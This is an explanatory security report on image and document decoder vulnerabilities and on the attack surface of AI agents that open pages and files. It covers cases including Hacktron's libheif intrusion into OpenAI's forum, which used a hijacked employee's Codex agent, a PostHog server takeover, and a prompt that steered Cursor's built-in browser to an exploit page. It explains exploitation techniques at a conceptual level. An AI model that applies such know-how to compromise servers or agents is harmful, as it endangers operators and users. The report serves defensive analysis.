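Apple reported the bug to the WebP developers on 6 September 2023. The next day, Apple updated its own devices and the developers published their first fix. Chrome's update followed on 12 September, so for five days anyone could see the fix in libwebp's public code while Chrome users had no protection. Attackers kept using the flaw after these updates. In late 2024, Beer received crash logs from phones attacked in November 2023, two months after the fix.

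Many other products used the same code. Firefox needed the same fix, according to Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) links to notices for ImageMagick and other image software. Apple labeled the flaw CVE-2023-41064, Google labeled it CVE-2023-4863, and neither company said at first that the two were the same. Apple's notice would therefore have given operators no reason to update their Linux servers.

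### The DNG attacks of 2024 and 2025

The next group of attacks used DNG, Adobe's open format for raw photographs, which store the camera sensor's data largely unprocessed. Photographers edit these files on computers, and few people send them by phone.

Apple fixed its flaw, CVE-2025-43300, on 20 August 2025. The company had a report that someone "may have" used it in an extremely sophisticated attack on specific people, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025). Apple gave no technical details, so Quarkslab, a French security company, compared the software before and after the update. Only six functions had changed in iOS, four of them trivially.

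A DNG file records the number of channels per pixel (three for red, green and blue, for instance) twice, once in its outer structure and once in the compressed picture inside. Apple's decoder didn't check that the two numbers agreed. It used one to work out how much memory to reserve and the other to unpack the rows, so a file with the right mismatch made it write about twice as much per row as it should have. Apple's fix checks each write against the end of the buffer and stops the decoder if the write would go past it.

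An attacker could deliver the malicious image through a second flaw, CVE-2025-55177 in WhatsApp, which made it possible to have a target's device fetch and process a file from any web address. Together, the two flaws could let an attacker take over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. Quarkslab adds that the choice of messaging service matters little to such an attack, except that some services alter images in transit, which may destroy the malicious file's crafted structure.

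Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for samples of the iPhone attack and came across six DNG files that attacked Samsung phones. The files were on VirusTotal, a public service that checks uploaded files for malware. They had WhatsApp-style names and contained spyware, which Unit 42 named LANDFALL. The spyware was made for particular Galaxy models and could record from the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy photos, contacts and call logs.

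The Samsung flaw, CVE-2025-21042, involved another feature of DNG, an optional list of processing steps for the decoder to carry out, such as correcting lens distortion. Each step specifies which colour planes it applies to. A normal colour picture has three planes, numbered 0 to 2, but the malicious files gave plane numbers in the thousands. Google Project Zero (2025) found that Samsung's library didn't check whether those planes existed. It calculated where the non-existent plane would be in memory and added a value from the file to whatever was there. An attacker could therefore choose which memory to change and how, which gave much more control than the libwebp flaw.

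The same function also miscalculated the last plane in a range, a basic mistake that normal testing should have found. Quramsoft, an outside supplier, wrote the closed-source library. The files looked odd on inspection. A normal DNG has a handful of processing steps, while the one Project Zero examined had thousands, for pictures as small as one pixel.

WhatsApp saves downloaded pictures to the phone's shared media store. A Samsung service that provides "intelligent" features to other apps periodically scans that store and decodes what it finds, and the exploit was written to run inside that service. Unit 42 thinks the attack may have needed no action by the owner. Project Zero is more cautious. WhatsApp isn't supposed to download pictures automatically from unknown senders, and Project Zero has seen no evidence that the attackers got round this, so the victim may have had to tap the picture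 once to download it. After that, the service would decode the picture whether or not the victim looked at it again.

Nobody has firmly identified the attackers. Unit 42 describes the spyware as commercial grade and sees similarities between its servers and those of Stealth Falcon, a group that reportedly operates from the United Arab Emirates, but doesn't consider the similarities proof. The files' upload locations suggest targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco.

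Samsung took much longer than Apple to release a fix. The first known sample dates from 23 July 2024, and someone reported the flaw privately to Samsung on 25 September. New samples were still appearing in January and February 2025, and Samsung fixed the flaw only in April. The flaw didn't get its CVE number until September 2025, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities (NVD, *CVE-2025-21042*).

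That September, Samsung also fixed CVE-2025-21043, another exploited DNG flaw in the same library, after WhatsApp reported it. A further Google report, which Vulners reposted, describes a flaw in Samsung's DNG decoder that closely resembles the one in Apple's. The decoder checked that the inner picture had the right width and height, but not that there was room for three channels. The report contains no evidence that anyone exploited this flaw.

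### The 2026 case

At the end of September 2026, Apple fixed CVE-2026-86950 in CoreGraphics, which also contained the JBIG2 flaw. Meta's product security team had reported the new flaw, according to Kovacs (2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). It was actively exploited, and the fix covers both iOS and macOS, according to Zorz (2026, *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)*). It was the second such zero-day that Apple had patched that year (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*).

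It's less certain that this was an image flaw. Arntz (2026) writes in *Update your iPhone, iPad, or Mac* that "a malicious file" triggered it, and CoreGraphics draws PDFs and other graphics as well as pictures. Meta owns WhatsApp, so the file may have been sent through WhatsApp, but that is only a reasonable guess. The case remains a probable image attack until somebody publishes an analysis of the file.

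### What recurs

In the JBIG2, libwebp and Apple DNG flaws, the decoder calculated how much memory to reserve by one method and how much data to write by another. The two results match for every file that an ordinary camera or program produces, so even years of normal use don't reveal the flaw. An attacker only needs a file for which they differ. The Samsung flaw was simpler, because the library used a number from the file without checking it. A check on every write, like the one Apple added in 2025, stops such overflows even when the programmer hasn't foreseen their cause.

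The victims had little use for most of the exploited formats, such as JBIG2, which was made for office scanners, and DNG, which is made for photographers. An earlier attack that Isosceles mentions used a flaw in how the font library FreeType handles PNG images inside fonts. Rare formats suit attackers because the decoders stay installed but few people examine their code. libwebp is a partial exception, because WebP is common on the web and its lossless mode had received a good deal of automated testing (fuzzing), though the testing missed the flaw.

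False file extensions often helped attackers reach these decoders. FORCEDENTRY used PDFs named ".gif", BLASTPASS used a WebP named ".png", and the Samsung files were DNGs named ".jpg" or ".jpeg". The Samsung service tried its usual decoders first and, when they failed, passed the file to the DNG decoder. This fallback was probably meant to handle photos with the wrong extension, but it also let strangers send raw camera files to a service intended for everyday pictures. Beer argues that developers should treat the file extension as untrusted input, like the rest of a message.

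The phones also did much of the image processing before anyone chose to look at a picture. iMessage prepared GIFs, the Wallet preview opened passes, and Samsung's service scanned the photo collection. Samsung's scanner is the closest of the three to an AI agent because it opened files automatically to offer AI features.

A flaw in a shared library can affect many products. Apple inherited its JBIG2 flaw from Xpdf, Samsung bought its image code from Quramsoft, and libwebp was part of several browsers and operating systems. An attacker who studies one such library learns about many products at once, but doesn't get an exploit that works on all of them. BLASTPASS depended on how Apple's system arranges memory, and Beer had trouble reproducing it until a colleague lent an iPhone with exactly the right version of iOS.

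### Whose attacks come to light

Most of the known victims are activists, journalists and others whom spyware buyers want to watch. This is partly because a reliable exploit of this kind is expensive and more likely to be discovered if used widely, so its owners save it for the targets that matter most to them. The list of known victims also depends on who gets examined. Citizen Lab found FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS because it checks the phones of people at risk, and Meta has reported several of the other flaws because it runs services that carried, or may have carried, the files.

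The public record of image attacks has large gaps, even for phones. Google Project Zero notes that researchers have published far less about image attacks on Android than on iPhones, and doesn't believe this is because Android attacks are rare. The first LANDFALL samples were on VirusTotal, a service for detecting malicious files, for about a year before anyone recognised them.

Even less is documented about attacks on servers and agents, too little to estimate how often attackers try them. Attackers did target servers that process pictures in 2016, using ImageTragick, a set of ImageMagick flaws that didn't require memory corruption. But intruders often have easier ways into a server, such as a stolen password or an unprotected address, so they may seldom need a decoder exploit. When they do need one, servers could be easier targets than phones in one respect, because many operators install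 the same public packages and container images. An attacker can therefore rehearse on an exact copy of the target, which Beer could do with an iPhone only after considerable effort.

Evidence is also harder to recover from a server. The 31 files on the Saudi activist's phone survived because iMessage keeps attachments and the owner had a backup. Operators of inference servers usually have no reason to keep an image after the server answers the request, so investigators who notice a strange crash a month later may have a log entry but no image file.

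## What happened when researchers attacked libheif in 2026?

One attack on a live server is well documented. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over OpenAI's help forum by uploading a picture, and then reached the company's internal code. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini published an account of the attack, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

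The picture was a HEIC file, the default format for iPhone photos. HEIC is part of a family of formats called HEIF. Server software commonly decodes HEIC files with libheif, an open-source C++ library that also reads AVIF, a related format for pictures on websites.

### From a forum upload to OpenAI's code

Hacktron had spent a few months looking for weaknesses at leading AI companies. OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a popular forum program, and the company behind Discourse hosts it. Members can log in through "Sign in with OpenAI", and Hacktron suspected that whoever controlled the forum could use this login connection to get into other OpenAI services.

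Discourse's own code had been hard to attack in the past, so the researchers looked at the libraries it depends on. Discourse normally checked uploaded images with FastImage, which couldn't read HEIC files. It sent those to ImageMagick for conversion, and ImageMagick passed them to libheif, a large C++ decoder. Any member could therefore upload a crafted file for libheif to decode.

| Date (times in UTC) | What happened |
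| --- | --- |
| 23 July | The team finds that the libheif package in Discourse's software lacks a fix |
| 24 July | It has an exploit that works only with ASLR switched off, and by night one that works with it on |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | It runs code on the forum's server and gains administrator access |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | It reports the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a service for such reports |
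| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | It enters employees' accounts, proves access to internal code and stops testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix, about 14 hours after the report |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes an advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |

The forum server didn't hold OpenAI's source code, so the team used a separate flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one account open several services. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, explains that an intruder could use the identity of someone who had logged in to the forum to open a ChatGPT or Codex session as that person. Some employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code.

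The researchers used one employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change to code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. The request involved only a README file, according to Trent. They chose this to prove their access without reading anything sensitive. Hacktron's campaign website lists a "dump" of private repositories among the things the bug could have allowed.

OpenAI's fix closed the route from the forum to the accounts, but fixing the forum itself took a little longer. The team reported the libheif problem to Discourse on the same Saturday. Discourse replied on Sunday and had a fix ready on Monday, along with a sandbox for image processing. Operators who run Discourse on their own servers had to rebuild the whole installation, because an update through the web interface might leave the old libheif in place.

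OpenAI said that it awarded the bounty only for the sign-in flaw, the second half of the chain, and that its program had explicitly excluded testing against the forum because Discourse hosts it. Trent thinks the sum was far too small for access to employees' accounts and internal code. In November OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Since 6 November Hacktron, which carried out the break-in, has been helping OpenAI test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

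### What the agent had to do with it

A forum's server processed the malicious image, and no AI agent looked at it. A forum on any other subject would have been just as easy to take over if it ran the same software. The headline of eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) combines several steps. The file got no further than the forum, and the researchers then used other people's accounts to reach OpenAI's internal GitHub.

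The agent extended the researchers' access in the last step of the attack. Someone who steals a ChatGPT account can read the owner's conversations. If the account has a connected agent, they can also use whatever the agent can use, which here included GitHub and could have included Slack and email. Codex was working correctly when it carried out a request from a valid login. Training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no injected text.

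According to the team, any service with an OpenAI login could have served as the way in, so an attacker with a stolen administrator password for another site might have got equally far without the crafted picture. For OpenAI, that makes the sign-in flaw more serious than the decoder flaw. The case still adds to the evidence on decoders, because the picture took over a server in everyday use, whereas the vLLM chain of February 2026 was a demonstration. The attackers were researchers and meant no harm.

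### Which flaw was it?

Several reports identify the libheif flaw as CVE-2026-32882, which is probably wrong, or at best partly right. These reports include Trent and Cornelißen's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), a German article that compares Hacktron's account with the public advisories.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026), a security company's copy of the official record, describes an out-of-bounds read that happens when libheif lays one picture over another and the upper one stores its transparency with fewer bits per pixel than its colours. The code uses the length of a colour row to step through the shorter transparency rows, so it reads past the end of the transparency data. For a picture of 100 by 50 pixels, it can read up to 3,123 bytes too far, and those bytes can appear in the finished picture. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) puts the flaw in the same class and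 lists a severity score of 7.1, based on the assumption that an attacker can't alter any data.

The bug that the Hacktron researchers describe does not match CVE-2026-32882 in either error type or fix date. They describe a heap overflow that let them both read and write outside the buffer. They say libheif's developers changed the faulty code in 2025 without marking the change as a security fix. CVE-2026-32882 was still present in version 1.21.2, and the fix, in version 1.22.0, became public only in May 2026.

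Two other numbers that have come up in connection with the research don't fit either:

- CVE-2026-32741 is a real overflow. A HEIF file can contain a mask, a one-channel picture that marks out an area. libheif reserved memory for the mask according to its stated width and height, but then copied in as much data as the file supplied, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026). This flaw also lasted until version 1.22.0, so its date is wrong too.
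- CVE-2026-84383 is the most severe of the three, with a score of 9.8. libheif could reserve one byte per pixel for a transparency layer and then write two. But Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) gives the affected versions as 1.22.0 up to 1.23.2, and the forum reportedly had 1.19.7.

The most likely explanation is that the overflow never got its own CVE number and reporters attached the nearest published one. In a September post, a developer whose scanner looks for these files listed the three CVEs, plus exploit attempts with "no CVE". CVE-2026-32882 may still have helped the team get past ASLR, but this is a guess.

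### How long the fix took to arrive

The delay therefore depends on which flaw you count from. The record for CVE-2026-32882 appeared on 19 May 2026. Only the year is available for the overflow, so the figures in the second row are minimums, counted from 31 December 2025.

| Counting from | To the attack on 25 July | To Debian's update on 8 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication of CVE-2026-32882 | 67 days | 81 days |
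| The unmarked change in libheif | At least 206 days | At least 220 days |

Discourse built its software package on Debian, a Linux distribution. Distributions like Debian usually keep an old version of a library for years and backport individual security fixes to it. This requires somebody to recognise a change as a security fix, and nothing marked the 2025 change as one. Cornelißen points out that Discourse's developers had little chance of noticing either, since libheif came in through ImageMagick and isn't on Discourse's list of dependencies.

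The May 2026 fixes had CVE numbers, but Debian still took nearly three months to release them. According to a Debian bug report, version 1.22.0 should fix the whole batch, but nobody had assessed which flaws affected which older versions. Ubuntu, which is derived from Debian, was faster. Its notice covering CVE-2026-32882, which LinuxBot reposted in *Ubuntu Security Update USN-8454-1*, has a lower number than Ubuntu's *USN-8479-1* (2026), dated 29 June. If Ubuntu numbers its notices in order, its fix was available at least 26 days before the attack and at least 40 days before Debian's.

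Even Debian's August update may not have helped a server like the forum's. Debian's *DSA-6417-1* fixes twelve CVEs in the package for Debian 13, but Trent writes that the forum ran on Debian 12 with libheif 1.19.7. Debian's *libheif*, the package's status page, lists 1.15.1 as the standard version for Debian 12 and still shows 1.19.7 in "backports", a separate archive of newer software versions for older systems. Discourse protected its customers itself.

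Debian has since stopped patching the old version for Debian 13. Debian's *Information on source package libheif* shows that this release has moved to version 1.23.6. Upgrading brings in every earlier fix, marked or not, but it can also bring in new flaws. Anyone who upgraded to 1.22.0 in May to fix CVE-2026-32882 and CVE-2026-32741 picked up CVE-2026-84383 and had to upgrade again to 1.23.2.

### What the AI models did and what people did

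The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for much of the technical work. On 23 July they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the packaged Discourse software and asked it to look for security problems in the installed libheif. It found that the package lacked some of the fixes in the original code. The next day it wrote an exploit that worked with ASLR off. Over several more sessions it failed to make the exploit reliable with ASLR on, as it normally is for Discourse.

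Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. The team gave it the same problem, and according to Cornelißen, the model had a working exploit for a Mac on the researchers' desk within three hours. It then adapted the exploit to a Discourse server, which had a different processor and memory manager. The team also tried the adapted exploit on its own Discourse-hosted forum.

The newer model got past the obstacle that had stopped the older one, and it did so in an evening. This suggests the newer model is more capable, but it wasn't a controlled test, because the researchers tried only one problem and by that evening had already spent a day learning what didn't work.

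The human researchers picked OpenAI as the target, suspected that the forum's login was a way in, noticed the unusual path that HEIC files took, and decided how to prove their access and when to stop. The team says that "skilled human guidance remained important". Finding the missing fix may have been the model's most useful contribution. The fix had been public for months, but noticing that it was missing required comparing an old package with newer code and seeing that one small difference mattered, which is slow and dull work for a person.

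### The wider campaign

After the forum, the team asked who else used libheif. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, the website for this research, lists attacks on several large services and products. Some used flaws that had no fix yet, and others used older flaws.

| Product | What Hacktron reports | Public notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discourse | Code execution by a logged-in user | Discourse's advisory of 28 July |
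| GitHub Enterprise, which companies run on their own servers | Code execution by a logged-in user | GitHub's release notes for version 3.21.5, as CVE-2026-19118 |
| Next.js, a framework for building websites | Code execution without any login | A notice of 25 August from Vercel, which develops Next.js |
| Slack | Code execution that exposed files | None linked; Hacktron links a video |
| Meta's main products | Code execution through an image upload | An advisory from libheif, none from Meta |

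The vendor's own notice supports each of the first three rows. For Slack and Meta, the public evidence is mainly Hacktron's own account. Hacktron sells security services and benefits from a dramatic list, but the confirmed cases make the other two believable. The site also mentions an unnamed company where the team could have leaked users' access tokens and keys to Amazon's cloud.

The team had to build a file for the version of libheif each service was running, which it identified from how the service responded to unusual files. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. Using AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the team took roughly one to three days per target to get from the first probe to code execution. Trent says the models cost under $3,000 for the whole campaign. Where the team couldn't run code, it could sometimes still read the server's memory, including other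 users' data, which is the source of the word "heist".

Of the affected software, Next.js matters to the most websites. It can use an image library called sharp to shrink and convert pictures before sending them to visitors. Most installations of sharp use a bundled copy of libheif, so updating Debian or Ubuntu does not replace the flawed decoder. The advisory for sharp, in Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, tells users to upgrade to version 0.35.4. It rates the problem "High" because sharp has no networking features of its own, although two of the underlying flaws are "Critical". However, a website that passes pictures from the internet to sharp can still expose the flaws to remote attackers.

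Vercel switched off AVIF processing for the sites it hosts. Cornelißen reports that people who host Next.js themselves need version 15.5.24 or 16.3.3, which for now pass AVIF images on unchanged. This protects the server but moves the risk to the visitor's browser, which has to decode the original file. Browser developers have much more experience dealing with hostile images.

### Reading memory addresses from a thumbnail

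Hacktron kept the details of its exploits private, which made its account hard to check. In October the London security company FORTBRIDGE published a study that fills part of the gap, *WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026). It describes a laboratory attack on WordPress, the program behind a large share of the world's websites, using another libheif flaw. A file can store its two colour channels with different numbers of bits. libheif reserved one byte per value for the second channel but moved through it in steps of two, so the data ran past the end of the block, as in most of the overflows described so far.

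To get past ASLR, FORTBRIDGE used the smaller copies that WordPress makes of every uploaded picture and lets the uploader see. It first uploaded pictures that made libheif read memory outside its buffers and treat it as image data. The smaller copies then contained that memory as coloured pixels, and Tiron's program worked back from the colours to the addresses of the server's libraries. The leaked memory also revealed which of two known software versions the server was running. The program then built the file that took over the server.

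This is the same kind of thumbnail leak as the hypothetical palette example in the first section, and it isn't limited to WordPress. *JLSEC-2026-1096*, an advisory from the Julia programming language's security database, describes two libheif bugs that also disclose memory through returned pictures. It lists WordPress, sharp and ImageMagick among the affected software, and says that version 1.22.0 fixes the bugs. An attacker can see much less if a service passes the pixels to a model without returning the picture, though a model that describes the picture in detail would reveal a little.

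The WordPress attack succeeded in 6 of 8 runs on Ubuntu and 22 of 24 on Debian, each time against a freshly started server. Those are high rates for an attack on memory, but they apply to only two combinations of software versions, with a fixed number of worker processes. The attacker also needs an account that can upload files, which on a standard WordPress site means the Author role or higher. A plugin that accepts pictures from guests might remove that requirement, but Tiron didn't test this. FORTBRIDGE had earlier built a similar attack on Next.js, so two independent teams now have working exploits against servers that use libheif.

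### Who noticed

Hacktron's team uploaded thousands of malformed images during the campaign, and the services' image processing crashed repeatedly. As far as the team knows, only the online-shop platform Shopify noticed.

Other companies may have seen the crashes and said nothing, or looked into them without tracing them to Hacktron. But if most of them missed Hacktron's thousands of failed attempts, they would probably also miss a more careful attacker who never disclosed the attack.

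## How exposed is an agent that opens web pages and documents?

An agent that opens a web page in a browser runs much more code on untrusted input than one that only decodes pictures. Besides images, a page can contain stylesheets, scripts, fonts, video and PDFs, and each goes through a different parser. On 3 February 2026 GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, listed a heap overflow in libvpx, a video decoder inside Chrome. Ten days later it added a flaw in Chrome's stylesheet code that attackers have exploited. In June, attackers were also using a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11645 (GCVE-0-2026-11645)* (2026). Google fixed it in Chrome 149.

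*SoK: Taxonomizing the Low-Level Attack Surface of Modern Web Browsers* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of each part of Chrome. The HTML engine has about 10 million lines of code, the media decoders 4 million, V8 3 million, the parsers for fonts, XML and similar formats 1 million, and the PDF engine half a million. Graphics code adds another 33 million lines, some of which a web page can also reach.

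The team also sorted 2,233 memory-corruption reports from Chrome and Firefox, dated 2016 to 2025, by the kind of input that triggered them. A language model did much of the sorting, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with every label. Images, fonts, video, network packets and security certificates account for 170 reports, or under 8%. At least 1,096, about half, involve scripts or the browser functions that scripts call.

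Scripts also make other flaws easier to exploit. An attacker can use JavaScript on a web page to do the kind of calculations for which NSO Group had to build a computer out of JBIG2 drawing commands.

### Extracted text and rendered pages

Many agents can read a page without a browser. A simple fetch tool downloads the HTML, removes the markup and gives the model the remaining text.

| Content | Fetch tool that extracts text | Browser that renders the page |
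| --- | --- | --- |
| Network data and compression | Parses it | Parses it |
| HTML | Parses it | Parses it |
| Stylesheets and fonts | Usually ignores them | Parses them |
| Scripts | Ignores them | Runs them |
| Images, audio and video | Ignores them unless the agent asks for the file | Decodes them |
| PDF | Needs a separate text extractor | Usually has a built-in viewer |

The fetch tool avoids most of the code behind those 2,233 reports. Only 160 of them concern a page's own markup, layout and styling. But some tools that return text open the page in a browser first, because many websites use scripts to load their text. These tools are as exposed as any browser, even though the model never receives a picture. An operator can check whether a tool does this by giving it a test page whose text appears only after a script runs.

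Agents that use a browser may also lack some of its usual protections. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) sent eight browser agents to a harmless test page on Google's list of dangerous websites, and six showed no warning. The list can't stop an attack from a new address, but an agent without it is also exposed to attacks that Google already knows about.

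### The PostHog break-in

PostHog makes software that shows companies how people use their websites. One feature displays a heatmap of visitors' clicks over a screenshot of the page. To take the screenshot, a PostHog server opened the page in Chromium using Playwright, Microsoft's library for automating browsers. Many browsing agents also load an address that somebody else supplied and return a picture of the page.

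In May 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, one of the researchers who broke into OpenAI's forum two months later, took over the PostHog server through this feature. Jaiswal writes in *Breaking into PostHog* that the server ran Chromium 139.0.7258.5. Google had released Chrome 139 in August 2025, so the browser was about nine major versions behind. PostHog had also switched off Chrome's sandbox.

Jaiswal could use a known flaw because Chromium's fixes are public. A fix often comes with a small test that triggers the original error, so that developers can check it hasn't returned. The public CVE record lists the versions that lack the fix. Someone attacking a browser from the previous summer can therefore search many months of fixes for a flaw that suits the target.

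A colleague already had an exploit for one such flaw, but it worked only on ARM processors, and Jaiswal assumed that PostHog's servers used x86. Another V8 flaw, CVE-2026-7899, could be exploited on x86 and was present in PostHog's version. Jaiswal wrote an exploit for it with Claude and was running commands on the server after about 36 hours.

The commands ran in a container that held production credentials in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The credentials included database passwords, encryption keys and keys to other services. Jaiswal says this amounted to access to the production database. PostHog's *Security advisories* confirms that the credentials were exposed, but says nobody viewed or changed customer data. The company bases this on its cloud logs and the researchers' statement.

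PostHog learned of the break-in by luck. While writing the report, Jaiswal saved some of the stolen credentials in a private note on GitHub, whose automatic scanner recognised them. The alert came at 23:55 UTC on 29 May, and PostHog had updated Chromium by 02:40. It also began replacing the credentials and moving its browsers from its own containers to an outside service.

PostHog concluded that a sandbox would have confined the exploit to the browser process. Jaiswal would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. The company had planned to turn it on but had not yet done so.

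### How old are the browsers in AI products?

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, reports that many browsers with built-in agents run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. It doesn't name the products, so nobody else can check the claim directly. Ukani's team did name products, and found only one seriously outdated browser among its eight agents. This was Director, made by Browserbase, which runs browsers in the cloud, and it had a current version of Chromium by 13 November 2025.

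The published measurements cover different products on different dates:

| Product | Date | Chromium version | Chrome at the time | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director, a browser agent | 19 September 2025 | 124 | 140 | Ukani and colleagues |
| Cursor and Windsurf, AI coding editors | October 2025 | 132 | 141 | OX Security |
| Cursor | 15 April 2026 | 142 | 147 | Hacktron |
| Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant | 15 April 2026 | 146 | 147 | Hacktron |
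| PostHog's screenshot tool | Late May 2026 | 139 | About 148 | Jaiswal |

The April figures come from Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), which lists the applications on one computer and reports spending $2,283 to have Claude write an exploit for an old version. A single computer is a small sample, and its owner may have missed some updates. The author's own Chrome was also out of date. The lag isn't limited to AI products, since Slack on the same computer used Chromium 132.

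Desktop applications fall behind on Chromium updates because many of them use Electron, a framework that packs a copy of Chromium into each application. Updating Chrome on the same computer doesn't update that copy. The AI editors Cursor and Windsurf need an extra step to update because both began as modified versions of Microsoft's editor VS Code. OX Security's *the curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* found in 2025 that VS Code had a current Chromium. Cursor and Windsurf were based on an older VS Code and couldn't get the newer browser until they merged their own changes into a newer VS Code.

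In *Forked and Forgotten*, its follow-up from October 2025, OX Security counted at least 94 known flaws in the editors' Chromium and triggered one. The attack started with a link that gave Cursor a prompt. The prompt told Cursor to use its built-in browser to open a web page that contained the malicious code, so a scanner that checked only the prompt would have found no exploit. The demonstration crashed the browser but didn't run any commands. Cursor replied that users crashing their own editor was outside the scope of its security programme, and Windsurf hadn't replied when OX Security published.

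That reply understates the problem, because attackers can sometimes turn memory corruption that causes a crash into a takeover. But the count of 94 probably overstates it. OX Security itself notes that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop application, and a programmer on Hacker News, a discussion site, similarly noted that Electron applications often don't run untrusted code. Even with an old browser, an assistant that displays only its maker's own pages gives an attacker far fewer openings than one that opens any link a user or a prompt supplies.

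Version numbers can also be misleading because some browsers deliberately stay on an older version and backport security fixes to it, according to Chromium Drift, a website that tracks how far browsers lag behind Chrome. Vivaldi did this in spring 2026, when it was on version 146 but included fixes from 147. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, was hard to measure for the tracker because Perplexity blocks automated downloads.

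A product that is one Chrome version behind is now also behind by less time, because Google planned to move Chrome from a four-week to a two-week release schedule in September 2026. It can still lack many fixes. Two Chrome updates in mid-2026 fixed over 1,000 security bugs between them (Mehrotra, *Google's AI is digging up Chrome bugs that humans missed for years*, 2026). Google now uses its Gemini models to find bugs and help fix them (Google, *Stronger with every update*, 2026). Chrome 158, released in November, fixed another 204, six of them critical (Arntz, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, 2026). Most of these bugs will never become working exploits. Still, a product that is two versions behind in 2026 may lack more fixes than Cursor did in 2025 after seven months without a Chromium update.

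Automation packages have a similar problem. Each release of Playwright is built to work with a particular Chromium build, and developers often stay on one version of the package so that an update doesn't break their program. The browser then isn't updated until the package is. Browser Use, an open-source agent that Ukani's team tested, first looks for the user's installed copy of Chrome, which normally updates itself. It uses Playwright's Chromium only if it can't find Chrome.

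### Why operators switch off the sandbox

Chrome runs the code that handles web pages in a sandbox, so that taking over that code doesn't immediately give an attacker the whole machine. The `--no-sandbox` switch turns off all sandboxing, and Chromium's documentation describes it as meant for testing. Operators often use it on production servers anyway, because containers commonly restrict the Linux features the sandbox relies on, and Chrome refuses to start if it can't set up the sandbox.

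Playwright's developers eventually made running the browser without its sandbox the default. They had tried to help users configure Docker properly, but this required a special list of permitted system calls. According to the note on the change, most users ended up using `--no-sandbox` anyway, so the new default would save them "a hassle". The developers gave no figures, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many servers or agents run this way. Playwright's earlier documentation had suggested switching the sandbox off only for people who "absolutely trust" the pages they open, a condition that an agent following search results can't meet.

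Some tools have gone back to sandboxing Chromium by default, so jobs again fail in containers that don't support it. A user of Crawlee, a web-crawling package that can use Playwright, posted an error that appeared after an update (recent-teal, *Chromium sandboxing failed*). The recommended fix in the error message was to configure the container to support sandboxing, and the alternative was to launch Chromium without a sandbox. The alternative takes one line of code, which makes it attractive to someone who needs to restart a failed job.

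Credentials inside a container can still be exposed without a sandbox, though operators may also feel that the container makes the sandbox unnecessary. PostHog's container limited what Jaiswal could reach directly, but the credentials were inside it, and an agent's credentials are likely to be inside its container too.

### Documents contain other files

A PDF can contain fonts, forms, scripts, attachments and pictures in several formats, including JBIG2 and JPEG 2000. A .docx file is a ZIP archive of XML files and images. If a customer emails an agent a ZIP file containing a Word document, an archive tool may unpack it, LibreOffice may convert the document to PDF, and a PDF reader may turn each page into a picture for the model. An attacker can therefore target three programs before the inference server receives anything, as well as the font and image libraries that some of them call.

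Zheng and colleagues count 166 memory-corruption reports in Chrome's PDF engine, which is a lot for about half a million lines of code. The media decoders and the font and XML parsers have about ten times as much code, yet the code that handles images, fonts, video, packets and certificates had only 170 reports across both browsers. The comparison is rough because researchers may have searched PDF code harder, and they often report image bugs to the image library's developers. Of the 166 PDF reports, 74 concern XFA, an old technology for interactive forms that few agents need.

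All 166 flaws corrupted memory only in Chrome's least privileged processes, because scripts in a PDF can't use the rest of the browser. A server program that opens PDFs outside a browser doesn't get that protection automatically.

Text extraction avoids many of these parsers, but a text extractor can still be attacked, even if it is written in a memory-safe language. Apache Tika, a Java toolkit that extracts text from many file types, had a serious flaw in how it handled XFA forms in PDFs. These forms are written in XML, which can refer to other files and addresses, and Tika followed those references. A crafted PDF could make the server read its own private files or send requests to systems inside the operator's network. The first advisory, in August 2025, named only Tika's PDF module, but the fix was in the core package, so operators who updated only the module remained vulnerable. The Apache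 Software Foundation published a broader notice, CVE-2025-66516, in December 2025, which covers versions of the core package up to 3.2.1.

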